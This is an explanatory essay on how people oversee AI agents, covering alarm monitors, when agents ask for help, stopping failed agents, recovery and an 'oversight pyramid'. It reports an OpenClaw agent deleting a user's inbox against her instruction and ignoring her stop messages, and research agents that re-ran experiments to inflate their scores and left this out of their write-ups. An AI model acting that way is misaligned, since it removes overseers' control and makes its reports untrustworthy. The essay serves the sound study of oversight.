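A monitor that checks an agent at every step has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore waits for evidence to build up, as a gambler's winnings do, before it raises an alarm.

The monitor checks for warning signs, such as an agent repeating an action that has already failed. It starts with an evidence score of 1. Each step multiplies the score by a number above 1 if it shows a warning sign and below 1 if it doesn't. The monitor intervenes when the score reaches a fixed threshold, which was 100 in the test.

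With the settings from the test, each step with a warning sign raises the score by about 6.5%, and each clean step lowers it by about 23%. The score therefore grows only if warning signs appear in more than about four steps out of five. Even an agent that shows them at every step would run for 73 steps before the monitor stopped it. A few warning signs in a good run have little effect, because the clean steps soon cancel them out.

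The threshold limits false alarms because a score that tends to shrink in good runs will rarely reach 100. If warning signs stay below the chosen rate in every good run, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100. Real runs don't always meet this condition, and Chen and colleagues allowed 10% of the good runs used for training to exceed that rate.

In a test on 120 attempts by a small model to repair software, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This reduced text processing by 34%.

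Of the 32 alarms, 29 were correct, but mainly because this agent failed so often. If the monitor caught the same share of failures and stopped the same share of successes with an agent that failed only 10% of the time, it would raise about three correct alarms and 12 false ones in 100 runs. An overseer who finds nothing wrong four times out of five will probably start to ignore the monitor, so firms need to adjust the threshold as their agents improve.

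### The agent asks, a monitor flags, or the person notices

An agent can ask a precise question because it has just been working with the files, but it won't ask about an error it hasn't recognised, such as the duplicate payment. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (April 2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested how well agents could tell when to ask. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information in each. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

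When given all the information it needed, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to find the gaps and ask, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks and guessed the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. These figures describe agents from early 2026, and labs have released stronger models since.

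A monitor works even when the agent is confidently wrong. A simple one could have caught the €4,800 duplicate by comparing each new bill with earlier payments to the same supplier. But it would also flag the rent every month, because the amount and the landlord never change. Someone has to think of each check in advance and deal with its false alarms.

People can notice things that nobody thought to check for. The manager may remember paying the supplier last week, or hear on the phone that a customer has gone bankrupt. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising groups of robots, states that no general measure reliably predicts whether a plan will work once the robots start carrying it out, and concludes that human expertise remains essential. But noticing takes attention, and people overseeing several agents often don't notice even when one has stopped.

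The manager therefore needs agents that ask about missing information and preferences, and monitors that watch for serious mistakes someone can describe in advance. The manager can then use their remaining time to review a sample of the work that neither an agent nor a monitor has flagged.

### How an agent can learn when to ask

An agent that learns when to ask needs a reason to ask and a reason not to. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses either to carry it out ("play") or to "ask". At the same time, the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the person oversees, in which case the person can change or stop it.

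In the main version, the agent and the person receive the same reward. They lose a lot for an unsafe action and a little for each question and each check. In one experiment, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If a check always prevents the harm, the combined 0.2-point penalty is worth taking whenever the chance of harm is above 0.4%. This is the value-of-intervention rule, but the agent learns the threshold from experience.

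That experiment used a small grid in which an agent had learned efficient routes before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated person knew which moves were dangerous but not where the goal was, and picked a safe move at random. After training, the agent asked and the person oversaw when the agent was near the lava, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. The two intervened in about 28% of steps, down from about half at the start.

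Overman and Bayati then had two language models play the agent and the person in scenarios such as granting guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting without asking cannot make the person worse off. If the two have identical rewards, this follows immediately, because whatever raises one total raises the other. The more general proof splits each player's total into a shared part and a private part that the player's own choices don't affect. If the agent gains by not asking, the shared part must have risen, so the person can't lose as long as fewer questions don't reduce the person's private part. This condition fails if, for example, the person is a trainee who learns from the agent's questions.

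The guarantee relies on the agent's and the person's interests being closely linked, and the person in the game can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. The smart-lock experiment had no human participants, and the researchers marked the risky points in advance, so the training rewarded questions in the right places. In the invoice example, nobody marks the reminder in the agent's inbox as risky. The results show that an agent can learn to ask selectively when the training identifies the risks, but they are weaker evidence that it would ask about risks nobody foresaw.

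**Questions as warnings.** A good question can still fail if the person doesn't take it seriously. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the human operator can't see. A safe grab is worth 430 points on average and a dangerous one costs 840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so the grab looks worthwhile:

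0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

The operator would therefore approve the grab even if the robot asked. Asking loses them 100 points, so a robot that expects approval has no reason to ask. It goes ahead, and the shelf will probably collapse. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the robot asks, the operator stops the grab, and they lose only the 100 points.

An invoice agent that prompts the manager about every payment has the same problem, because the prompts give the manager no useful information. A rare prompt that includes a reason, such as "We paid this supplier the same amount last week", is much more likely to change the manager's decision.

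Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, to ask better questions about gaps it couldn't fill itself. Their score rewards finding these gaps and penalises irrelevant questions, so an agent that finds four out of five gaps but asks 50 questions scores only 14.5%. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work, which suggests that the model had learned something general about spotting such gaps.

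In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent asks the user a question only if it expects the answer to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent keeps updating its estimate of its own chance of success and hands over to a stronger model when that has the higher expected value. This works only if the estimate is accurate, because an overconfident agent would ask for help too late or not at all.

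### Sharing one person among many robots

Robotics researchers worked on allocating human attention before AI agents were common. In *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy et al., 2019), 12 people each supervised four simulated robots, and the researchers recorded which robot they chose to steer. A program learned from those choices and then picked which robot to steer when the same people supervised 12 robots. The robots performed significantly better with the program's help than when the participants chose for themselves.

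The program treated each choice as a comparison. If the manager helps the web shop agent at 10:00, the invoice agent may have needed help too, but less urgently. In simulations, the program matched the ideal choice 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler program that assumed every unchosen robot was fine. The ideal choice was the robot that would gain most from human control, which is close to the value-of-intervention rule.

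The researchers also tried highlighting the recommended robot while still showing all the others. This confused people, who preferred the program to switch between robots for them. Automatic switching is convenient, but it means the program controls what the person sees.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 robots and ten human supervisors. Its best method gave priority to robots that were stuck, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. At first, however, it left stuck robots idle so that supervisors could teach the others, because the robots learned from the help they received. Each supervisor stayed with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. The method achieved up to 8.8 times as much successful work per unit of human time as the alternatives.

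The advantage was small in a test with four real robot arms and two people. Hoque and colleagues suggest one reason is that a robot can be uncertain when several moves are equally good, even though it doesn't need help. Their model assumes that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots without delay. People overseeing AI agents can't do either, so a similar system for agents would have to allow for interaction time.

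### Action, plan or result

An agent can ask for approval of a single action, its whole plan, or the finished result. Approving single actions makes sense for the few that are costly and hard to undo, such as a large payment to a new supplier. For tasks with dozens of steps, Anthropic's Claude Code has a "Plan Mode", in which the agent shows its plan and the user can edit and approve it as a whole before the work begins. Anthropic says users mostly want to use their judgement on the overall strategy.

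A plan can't show problems that appear only during the work. Trinh and colleagues tested this by letting Claude Opus 4.6 read the description of each database task and ask questions, but not look at the database. The model found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. A manager who approves the plan "match each invoice to an order, then pay it" can't know that a reminder will arrive on Thursday. So the plan needs to specify when the agent must check with the manager, for instance if a bill matches an earlier payment.

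Reviewing only the result works well when mistakes are easy to fix, as with draft replies that the agent hasn't sent. It also avoids interrupting the agent. Vasudev and colleagues found that when interruptions ruined more runs than they rescued, choosing the best of several finished runs worked better than correcting one partway through. Reviewing only the result doesn't work for payments, because the money has already gone by then.

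People can also use their judgement before the work starts, as a human in command does. In an example from chiefmartec, a marketer could spend an hour setting out which claims and offers are allowed and which situations need a person, then check a sample of the agent's messages instead of reviewing every one. The rules apply the marketer's expertise to many decisions at once, but any mistake in them affects all of those decisions too.

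Such rules go out of date. If criminals start sending fake invoices in a supplier's name, a €1,000 approval limit that was sensible the day before may be far too high. Pan asked a senior leader at a global bank whether an agent's permissions could change in real time as conditions changed, and the leader called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. In a small firm, the manager can at least change the permissions by hand.

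## Stepping in when an agent fails

When an agent fails, the overseer has to notice the problem, understand what happened, decide what to do, act in time, undo the damage, and restart the agent so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. In the invoice case, the manager sees a second €4,800 payment in the log, traces it to the reminder, and decides to recall the payment. The manager then has to reach the bank before the transfer goes through, get the money back, and teach the agent not to treat reminders as invoices. Even if the manager understands the mistake, calling the bank a day late may still lose the money.

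### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent she ran on a Mac Mini, access to her email. She had told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting emails anyway, and the messages she sent from her phone to stop it had no effect. She ran to the computer and killed all the processes on it, according to her messages in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

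Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The news reports rely on her own posts and screenshots.

Yue noticed the problem while the agent was still deleting, and she rightly decided to stop it. But her stop messages were more text for the agent to read, and it was already disregarding one of her instructions. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the agent following instructions.

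The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes the larger volume of real email triggered compaction. Compaction condenses an agent's earlier history to free up space, and the summary can omit an instruction. If Yue is right, the test inbox was too small to reveal the fault, no matter how long she used it.

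When Yue confronted the agent, it wrote that it had broken her rule and would not do so again. That assurance means little, because another large inbox could trigger the same fault.

### Noticing and understanding the failure

Yue could see emails disappearing, but many failures are harder to notice because the agent keeps producing plausible work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing time to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents drifted from their instructions and were poor at abandoning approaches that weren't working.

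An overseer who checked on the third day would have seen working code and new results. A display that shows only whether an agent is active doesn't show whether it is making progress or has reached a dead end. It helps to write down in advance what the agent should have achieved by a certain time. The manager could also compare the month's total payments to each supplier with the total in the orders, which would reveal the duplicate even if every line in the log looked normal.

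When an agent fails, the original mistake often comes before the last thing that went wrong, which is where overseers naturally look. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 83 failed runs from a simulated banking service. In 78 of them, the agent had taken a wrong action or left out a necessary one. In 79% of those 78 runs, the first mistake came before the step where the failure appeared, by as many as 26 required steps.

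In one task, the agent had to deposit a $25 check and then close the customer's account. It left the amount out of the deposit instruction, so the deposit failed and the account couldn't be closed. When the agent tried to fix the error, it attributed the failure to the account information and repeated the faulty instruction. In the same example, a human operator found the missing amount, supplied it, and let the agent close the account only after the deposit had gone through.

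Looking for the part of the log with the most errors doesn't work well either. On average, 3.2 further errors followed the original one. Those later errors can fill the log, but fixing them would leave the cause in place. The overseer has to trace the failed action back to the information it relied on, then to the step that produced that information. In the invoice case, the payment came from an entry in the list of open bills, and that entry came from the reminder. If the log records where each entry came from, the manager can find this in a minute.

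### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have only been watching an automated system tend to take over badly when it fails. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Slides from SA Technologies divide the problem into detecting the failure and working out what state the system is in.

The second difficulty can be dangerous even when the controls show the right numbers. The slides give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

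The classic experiment is Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations based on stored knowledge. The researchers varied how much control participants had, then made the system fail and measured how long they took to decide without it. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

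Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the alternatives, and will probably remember why one was unsuitable. If they see only the route a program has chosen, they have to make that comparison from scratch when the program fails. Poor vigilance, too much trust, changes in the feedback people receive and a loss of skill over the years can add to the problem.

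A later experiment shows why firms accept this risk. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a simulated control task with different divisions of work between person and computer. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen actions. When the automation failed, as it did several times, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. A manager who judges an arrangement only while the automation is working will therefore choose too much automation.

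Both experiments used simulated tasks and predate modern AI agents, so they don't show how long someone overseeing three coding agents would take to recover. Most software can pause while a person catches up, which gives an overseer of software agents an advantage over a pilot. But switching between several agents makes catching up harder.

Keeping overseers involved in some decisions should help. For example, the manager could choose between the two repairs before reading the software agent's recommendation, then compare answers. This takes longer than clicking yes, so it increases interaction time and lowers fan-out. It makes the most sense for tasks the manager might have to take over.

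### Deciding and acting in time

An overseer usually has to respond to a failure before fully understanding it. If pausing causes little disruption, it is usually the best first move, because it prevents further damage without requiring a correct diagnosis. The manager can freeze all outgoing payments in a few seconds and find out about the reminder afterwards.

Pausing is riskier when the agent is halfway through a change. If the web shop agent has removed the old checkout page but not installed the new one, customers can't pay until someone finishes the job. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop partway through. A firm can make stopping safer by having the agent build the new page separately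 and switch over in one step.

The intervention works only if the whole process finishes before the harm occurs. Suppose the invoice agent orders the second payment at 10:00 and the bank executes it at 10:30. The manager finishes helping the web shop agent at 10:12 and sees the payment. The manager then spends six minutes finding the reminder, two deciding what to do and five getting through to the bank, and stops the transfer at 10:25. If the web shop problem takes until 10:20 instead, the same steps end at 10:33, three minutes after the bank has executed the payment.

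Making the manager three minutes faster would solve this case, but holding every payment until the evening would solve many more. Few suppliers care whether the money leaves at 10:30 or 18:00. Email programs that wait before sending a message work the same way. A delay does little harm when nobody is waiting for the result, and it gives the overseer time for the slow steps of noticing and understanding the problem.

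In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about AI agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear where in the process a person or a rule could stop the agent. They warn that a checkpoint after the agent has made a payment or sent a message "records consent too late".

They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and some products may have controls that their makers don't describe in public. The counts therefore don't show how many agents lack a stop, but they do show that a buyer would often struggle to find out whether an agent has one.

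The way to stop an agent should work from outside it, as killing the processes did for Yue. The manager could withdraw the invoice agent's access to the bank account or shut down the program. With a team of agents, the manager has to stop all of them, because a sub-agent might otherwise finish a payment after the main agent has stopped.

A sudden stop also has to be safe. Operators would be afraid to stop a drone that falls when it loses its connection. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic's usage policy from November 12, 2026 addresses this risk for physical equipment that could be dangerous. Operators must be able to monitor and stop the equipment, and it must remain safe if Claude disconnects.

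### Undoing the damage

Only two of the 63 sources that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. Recovery is easiest when the firm controls everything the agent touched. But if the reply agent has told the supplier that the second payment is on its way, the manager has to recover the money and send the supplier a correction.

Before undoing anything, the overseer needs to know how far the mistake spread. An agent that misread one reminder has probably misread others, so the manager should check every payment made since the agent started reading supplier emails. Restoring an earlier version can also destroy good work. If the firm restores Friday's copy of the web shop on Monday afternoon, it may lose the weekend's orders.

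People outside the firm may notice the damage first. A supplier may see the duplicate before the manager does, or a customer may receive someone else's address. They need a way to report the problem to a person who can act on it. Only one of the 63 sources clearly described how people affected by an agent's action could challenge it.

### Restarting the agent

Telling an agent what it did wrong often helps only for a while. Zhao and colleagues studied 173 runs in which an agent retried a task after receiving a diagnosis of its earlier failure and instructions to avoid it. Right after receiving the instructions, the agent followed them in 99% of runs. The share of runs in which it had not yet broken any instruction fell to 71% by the fifth step and below half by the thirteenth. In the banking tasks, which were the longest, the share fell below half by the eighth step.

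The measure is strict, because a run counts as failed from its first violation onwards, even if the agent follows every instruction after that. This strictness has a practical basis, since a single violation can mean a bill is paid twice. An overseer who corrects an agent, watches the next two steps and moves on will see only the period when the correction works best.

AgentTether, the repair program that Zhao and colleagues built, keeps monitoring the agent during its second attempt. When it finds repeated actions or departures from the plan, it adds a correction to what the agent reads next. It also limits how often it steps in, because too many corrections can derail a task that is going well.

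In the banking tasks, trying again fixed 27% of the failed runs. Giving the agent a diagnosis at the start raised this to 47%, and adding corrections during the run raised it to 59%. About four in ten still failed even with both, so a recovery plan can't rely on restarting alone.

If someone can state the rule exactly, a limit in the software is more reliable than a reminder to the agent. For example, the manager could have the payment system hold any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within 30 days. This limit would still apply after 13 steps or after compaction, when a reminder might no longer work.

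### What agents must do to make stepping in possible

An overseer's job is much easier if the agent stops when told, keeps a readable record, prefers steps that people can reverse, and reports failures truthfully. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents that cover some of these behaviors.

**Stopping when told.** Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude not to undermine people with legitimate authority who act as a check on AI, for instance when they tell it to stop. Claude should respect their decision even when it is confident that it is right. Anthropic puts this kind of safety above Claude's broader ethical judgement because training is imperfect and could produce a model with mistaken views or harmful values.

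The argument is strong because an agent that stops only when it agrees will keep going when its own judgement is at fault, which is when people most need to stop it. An agent that always stops when told will sometimes obey a mistaken order, and Anthropic accepts that drawback. Under the constitution, Claude can still object to an instruction or refuse to help, as long as it does so openly.

**Keeping a readable record.** Software outside the agent should record its actions, so that the record doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to mention. The agent can add its reasons. A manager who reads "Paid €4,800 to the supplier" knows what happened, and can also see the mistake if the agent adds "because an email dated Monday lists the bill as open". In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to give users the information they need to make their own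 informed decisions.

**Preferring reversible steps.** An agent clearing out an inbox can archive emails instead of deleting them, which achieves nearly the same thing. OpenAI says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world, and its Model Spec asks models to stay within bounds. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do anything that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to.

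**Reporting failures truthfully.** If Claude helps with only part of a task, Anthropic wants it to make clear what it isn't doing, rather than hand over deliberately weaker work and imply that this is its best. OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty. A manager who reads "I paid 14 bills but couldn't match two of them to an order" knows where to look, while "I processed all the bills" hides the problem.

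Both documents describe what the companies want, but training doesn't always achieve it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. A firm should therefore choose agents that cooperate with oversight, and also keep a way to stop them that works even if they don't cooperate.

### Why agents' reports are not enough

Recent research agents show how much an agent's report can differ from the work it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 hours each of computing time on graphics chips to invent a better way of training language models. One agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers compared the agents' results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

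After the researchers adjusted for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable's achieved none. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which they then reported. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

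Both write-ups also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods contributed little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. An overseer could therefore have checked every sentence, found nothing false, and still believed that the agents had succeeded. The missing information was in the transcripts and the list of training runs. Checking all this took the researchers time, which reduced the value of delegating the work. It is unclear whether the agents were cheating, confused or inconsistent.

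Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledged in June that GPT-5.6 sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. The independent evaluator METR tried to estimate how long a task Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, but more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. An overseer who uses an agent's reported successes to decide how long to leave it alone could also mistake cheating for success.

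Overseers need to check important results against evidence the agent didn't choose. The manager can compare the invoice agent's summary with the bank statement. Someone overseeing a research agent can ask for every run it made, including the failed ones, and repeat the most important result. Checking everything would take too long, so it makes sense to start with the claim that would cause the most harm if wrong.

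### Learning from past interventions

When the manager answers a question or corrects a payment, the intervention also provides information about what the agent does badly. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, used this information to reduce the need for future interventions. They studied a mild failure, asking a question when the answer is already clear. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam shouldn't ask which one if there is only one such draft. In four of the five model families they studied, the agents asked needlessly in more than 80% of clear cases.

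Each task gave an agent a one-line request and three items to choose from. The researchers made pairs of tasks with identical requests but different items, so that the request was clear in one and ambiguous in the other. The agent could either act or ask one question.

A set of fixed rules stood in for the human overseer. The rules had access to the correct item and triggered an intervention when the agent asked an unnecessary question. People who judged the cases without seeing the rules' verdicts agreed closely with those verdicts. The experiment is therefore evidence about which interventions people would endorse, but it doesn't show how a tired person overseeing four other agents would behave.

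**Measuring the burden.** Zavattari and colleagues measured the overseer's burden as:

burden = (tasks watched + 2 × interventions) / all tasks

Suppose an overseer watches 40 of 100 tasks and intervenes in 20 of them. The burden is (40 + 2 × 20) / 100, or 0.8. If the agent improves and needs only five interventions in the same 40 tasks, the burden falls to (40 + 2 × 5) / 100, or 0.5.

But the burden also falls if the overseer just watches fewer tasks, because failures in unwatched tasks don't count. With the original agent, an overseer who watches 20 tasks and intervenes in ten has a burden of 0.4, which looks even better than the real improvement. Zavattari and colleagues therefore also report how many failures there would be if the overseer watched everything. A firm that measures its overseers' workload should likewise check a sample of unwatched work for failures.

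The researchers examined the models' internal activity just before they either asked a question or acted, and found a pattern that predicted the choice. They then changed the pattern to test whether it caused the choice. This turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, depending on the model family. Random changes of the same kind affected at most one case in 74.

In four of the five families, the model asked for clarification even though its internal activity also showed that it had recognised the request as clear. Training these models to recognise ambiguous requests would therefore teach them something they could already do.

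The researchers then had software change the pattern only when a model was about to ask and had recognised the request as clear. This removed most of the simulated overseer's burden in all three repetitions, with a lowest plausible reduction of 59% in any of them, and the agent still asked questions when it needed to. Instructing the agent in its prompt instead increased the burden every time.

Making the change permanent was less predictable. One method retrained only the part of the model where the choice took place, and the other retrained the model to imitate the overseer's corrections. In one family, the first method worked consistently, while imitation damaged behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Imitation worked better in three families, and in the fifth the result varied between repetitions.

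Zavattari and colleagues hypothesised that a simple measurement of the model's internal patterns could predict which method would work. They wrote the rule down in advance, but it failed on the first new model family. When a revised rule also failed, they stopped, as they had agreed beforehand, rather than fit a third rule to the results. A developer would therefore have to try both methods on each model and check whether the model still asks when a request really is ambiguous.

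The tasks were small and artificial, and only five of 13 candidate families suited the study, because a model had to sometimes ask and sometimes act on clear requests. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a small firm using a commercial agent doesn't have.

A simpler result from the same project may be more useful to such a firm. In 45% to 67% of cases, three models repeated a question that the user had already answered. The problem disappeared when the researchers changed the surrounding software to show the agent its previous question. A manager who keeps a list of interventions and their causes can look for fixes like this. If the invoice agent has asked five times which account to use for the rent, the manager can add the answer to its instructions.

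## The pyramid: moving people from doing to overseeing

The pyramid has roughly five levels. At the base, people do the work themselves. One level up, they approve each action an agent proposes. Above that they review plans and finished results, and higher still they deal only with exceptions. At the top, a few people set the rules and audit samples of the work.

Suppose a bookkeeping company handles 30,000 invoices a month, and each employee has 125 hours a month to spend on them. The times below are invented to illustrate why the pyramid narrows.

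| What people do | Average human time per invoice | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 5 minutes | 20 |
| Approve each payment | 1 minute | 4 |
| Review plans and results | 30 seconds | 2 |
| Handle exceptions | 15 seconds | 1 |
| Set rules and audit | 7.5 seconds | Half of one person's time |

At the base of the pyramid, a clerk reads each invoice, finds the matching order and pays it. When people approve each payment, an agent reads the invoice and matches it to an order, and a clerk checks the proposed payment before the money leaves. When people review plans and results, a clerk agrees how the agent will handle a batch of 50 invoices and later checks the outcome. These two steps together take 25 minutes.

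When people handle exceptions, the agent pays 95% of invoices without anyone looking at them and passes the 5% it can't match to a person, who spends five minutes on each. At the top of the pyramid, someone decides which suppliers the agent may pay and up to what amount, then audits one payment in 100. Each audit takes ten minutes because the auditor starts from the bank statement and the original order instead of the agent's summary.

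Few companies would use only one level of the pyramid. This company might let the agent pay the electricity bill under a standing rule while a clerk still approves every payment to a new supplier.

### Where the image comes from

The pyramid has no known author, but several people in the industry describe the same shift from doing to overseeing. According to Workday, Joel Hellermark, founder of the AI company Sana, says people can approve "bodies of work" instead of individual tasks. Osmani, the software engineer, gave a talk on "software factories" at a 2026 conference. In the summary by the organiser, AI Engineer (2026), agents do the work and produce evidence, and people make decisions at the checkpoints where their judgement has the most effect.

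At the level of exceptions, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects a new kind of inbox in which millions of agents report problems to one person and ask for instructions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI companies want to give you a new job*.

Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, told a conference in June 2026 he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and managed tens of thousands on some days. An eight-hour day divided among 10,000 agents leaves less than three seconds for each. Nobody can review a plan in that time, so managing that many agents has to mean setting rules and handling the occasional exception.

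### Fewer people, or less attention for each task

When people say that fewer humans will oversee more agents, they may mean that a company will employ fewer people. They may also mean that the same people will give each task less attention. These can happen separately, because the number of people also depends on how much work there is:

people needed = tasks × human time per task / working time per person

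Suppose the bookkeeping company moves from approving each payment to handling exceptions, which cuts the human time per invoice from one minute to 15 seconds.

| What happens | Invoices a month | Time per invoice | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 30,000 | 1 minute | 4 |
| It moves up, and the volume stays the same | 30,000 | 15 seconds | 1 |
| It moves up, and the volume quadruples | 120,000 | 15 seconds | 4 |
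| It moves up, and the volume grows eightfold | 240,000 | 15 seconds | 8 |
| It doesn't move, and half its customers leave | 15,000 | 1 minute | 2 |

If lower prices bring in four times as many invoices, all four employees keep their jobs, but each invoice gets a quarter of the attention. If half the customers leave, two people lose their jobs and the remaining two check every payment as carefully as before.

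More mistakes also get through as the volume grows. If the agent pays one invoice in 1,000 wrongly, it makes 30 wrong payments a month at the old volume and 120 after the volume quadruples, and the same four people have to find them.

OpenAI's research staff seem to be giving less attention to each task, while the number of staff holds steady or grows. According to the Spanish-language news site Infobae (2026), each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day by autumn 2026, 11 times as much as in May. That comes to about 320 agent-hours a week. A researcher who spent a 40-hour week only supervising agents would have seven and a half minutes for each agent-hour, compared with well over an hour in May. Meanwhile, OpenAI recorded 77% more human working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because it had hired more people for that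 work.

### Levels of automation, levels of autonomy and the company pyramid

Engineers ranked ways of dividing work between people and machines decades before anyone drew this pyramid. In 1978, Sheridan, the engineer who described supervisory control, and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work. In its best-known version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The simulated drones that fired unless an operator objected within 30 seconds were at level 6.

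*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale into a model with types of automation as well as levels. An invoice agent can then rank high for reading bills and low for paying them. But neither version includes the number of machines each person supervises, so the level would be the same whether an operator had 30 seconds to object to one drone or to each of 40 drones. The pyramid adds the number of people and the idea that a task can move up over time.

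*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. In its example, a user asks the same agent, with the same model and tools at every level, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level the user is an *operator*, who plans the research while the agent suggests searches. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. A *consultant* comments and can pause the agent, but the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. An *observer* can read the log and press an emergency off switch.

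Feng and colleagues' labels are easy to confuse with the levels of the pyramid. The approver's role is closest to handling exceptions, because the approver doesn't approve every action. The observer has less power than the people at the top of the pyramid, who can change an agent's rules as well as shut it down.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines another scale, which rates an agent's independence separately from the actions it may take part in. The levels run from A0, where an agent may only observe, to A4, where it may act within limits and pass some of its authority to other agents. At A1 it can propose a payment but not make one, at A2 it can pay only with confirmation, and at A3 it can pay alone within set limits. A manager can therefore let an agent work on large payments without letting it send them.

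The company pyramid shows jobs, with junior staff at its wide base, and people worry that agents will take the juniors' work. Luke Drago, who writes about AI and the economy, uses the term "pyramid replacement" for companies that stop hiring juniors and then cut jobs layer by layer from the bottom. In *Pyramids to cylinders*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz imagines a company with one leader, seven managers and 49 employees, where agents replace all 49. Headcount would fall by about 85%, but each manager would still have seven subordinates, all of them agents.

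In that company, the managers could give each agent as much attention as they used to give each employee. Tunguz also describes a "rocket ship" in which one director, seven managers and 21 employees all manage agents, so the juniors keep their jobs but become overseers. Removing junior jobs from the company pyramid and moving people up the oversight pyramid are therefore separate changes, though a company may make both at once.

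### What justifies a move up

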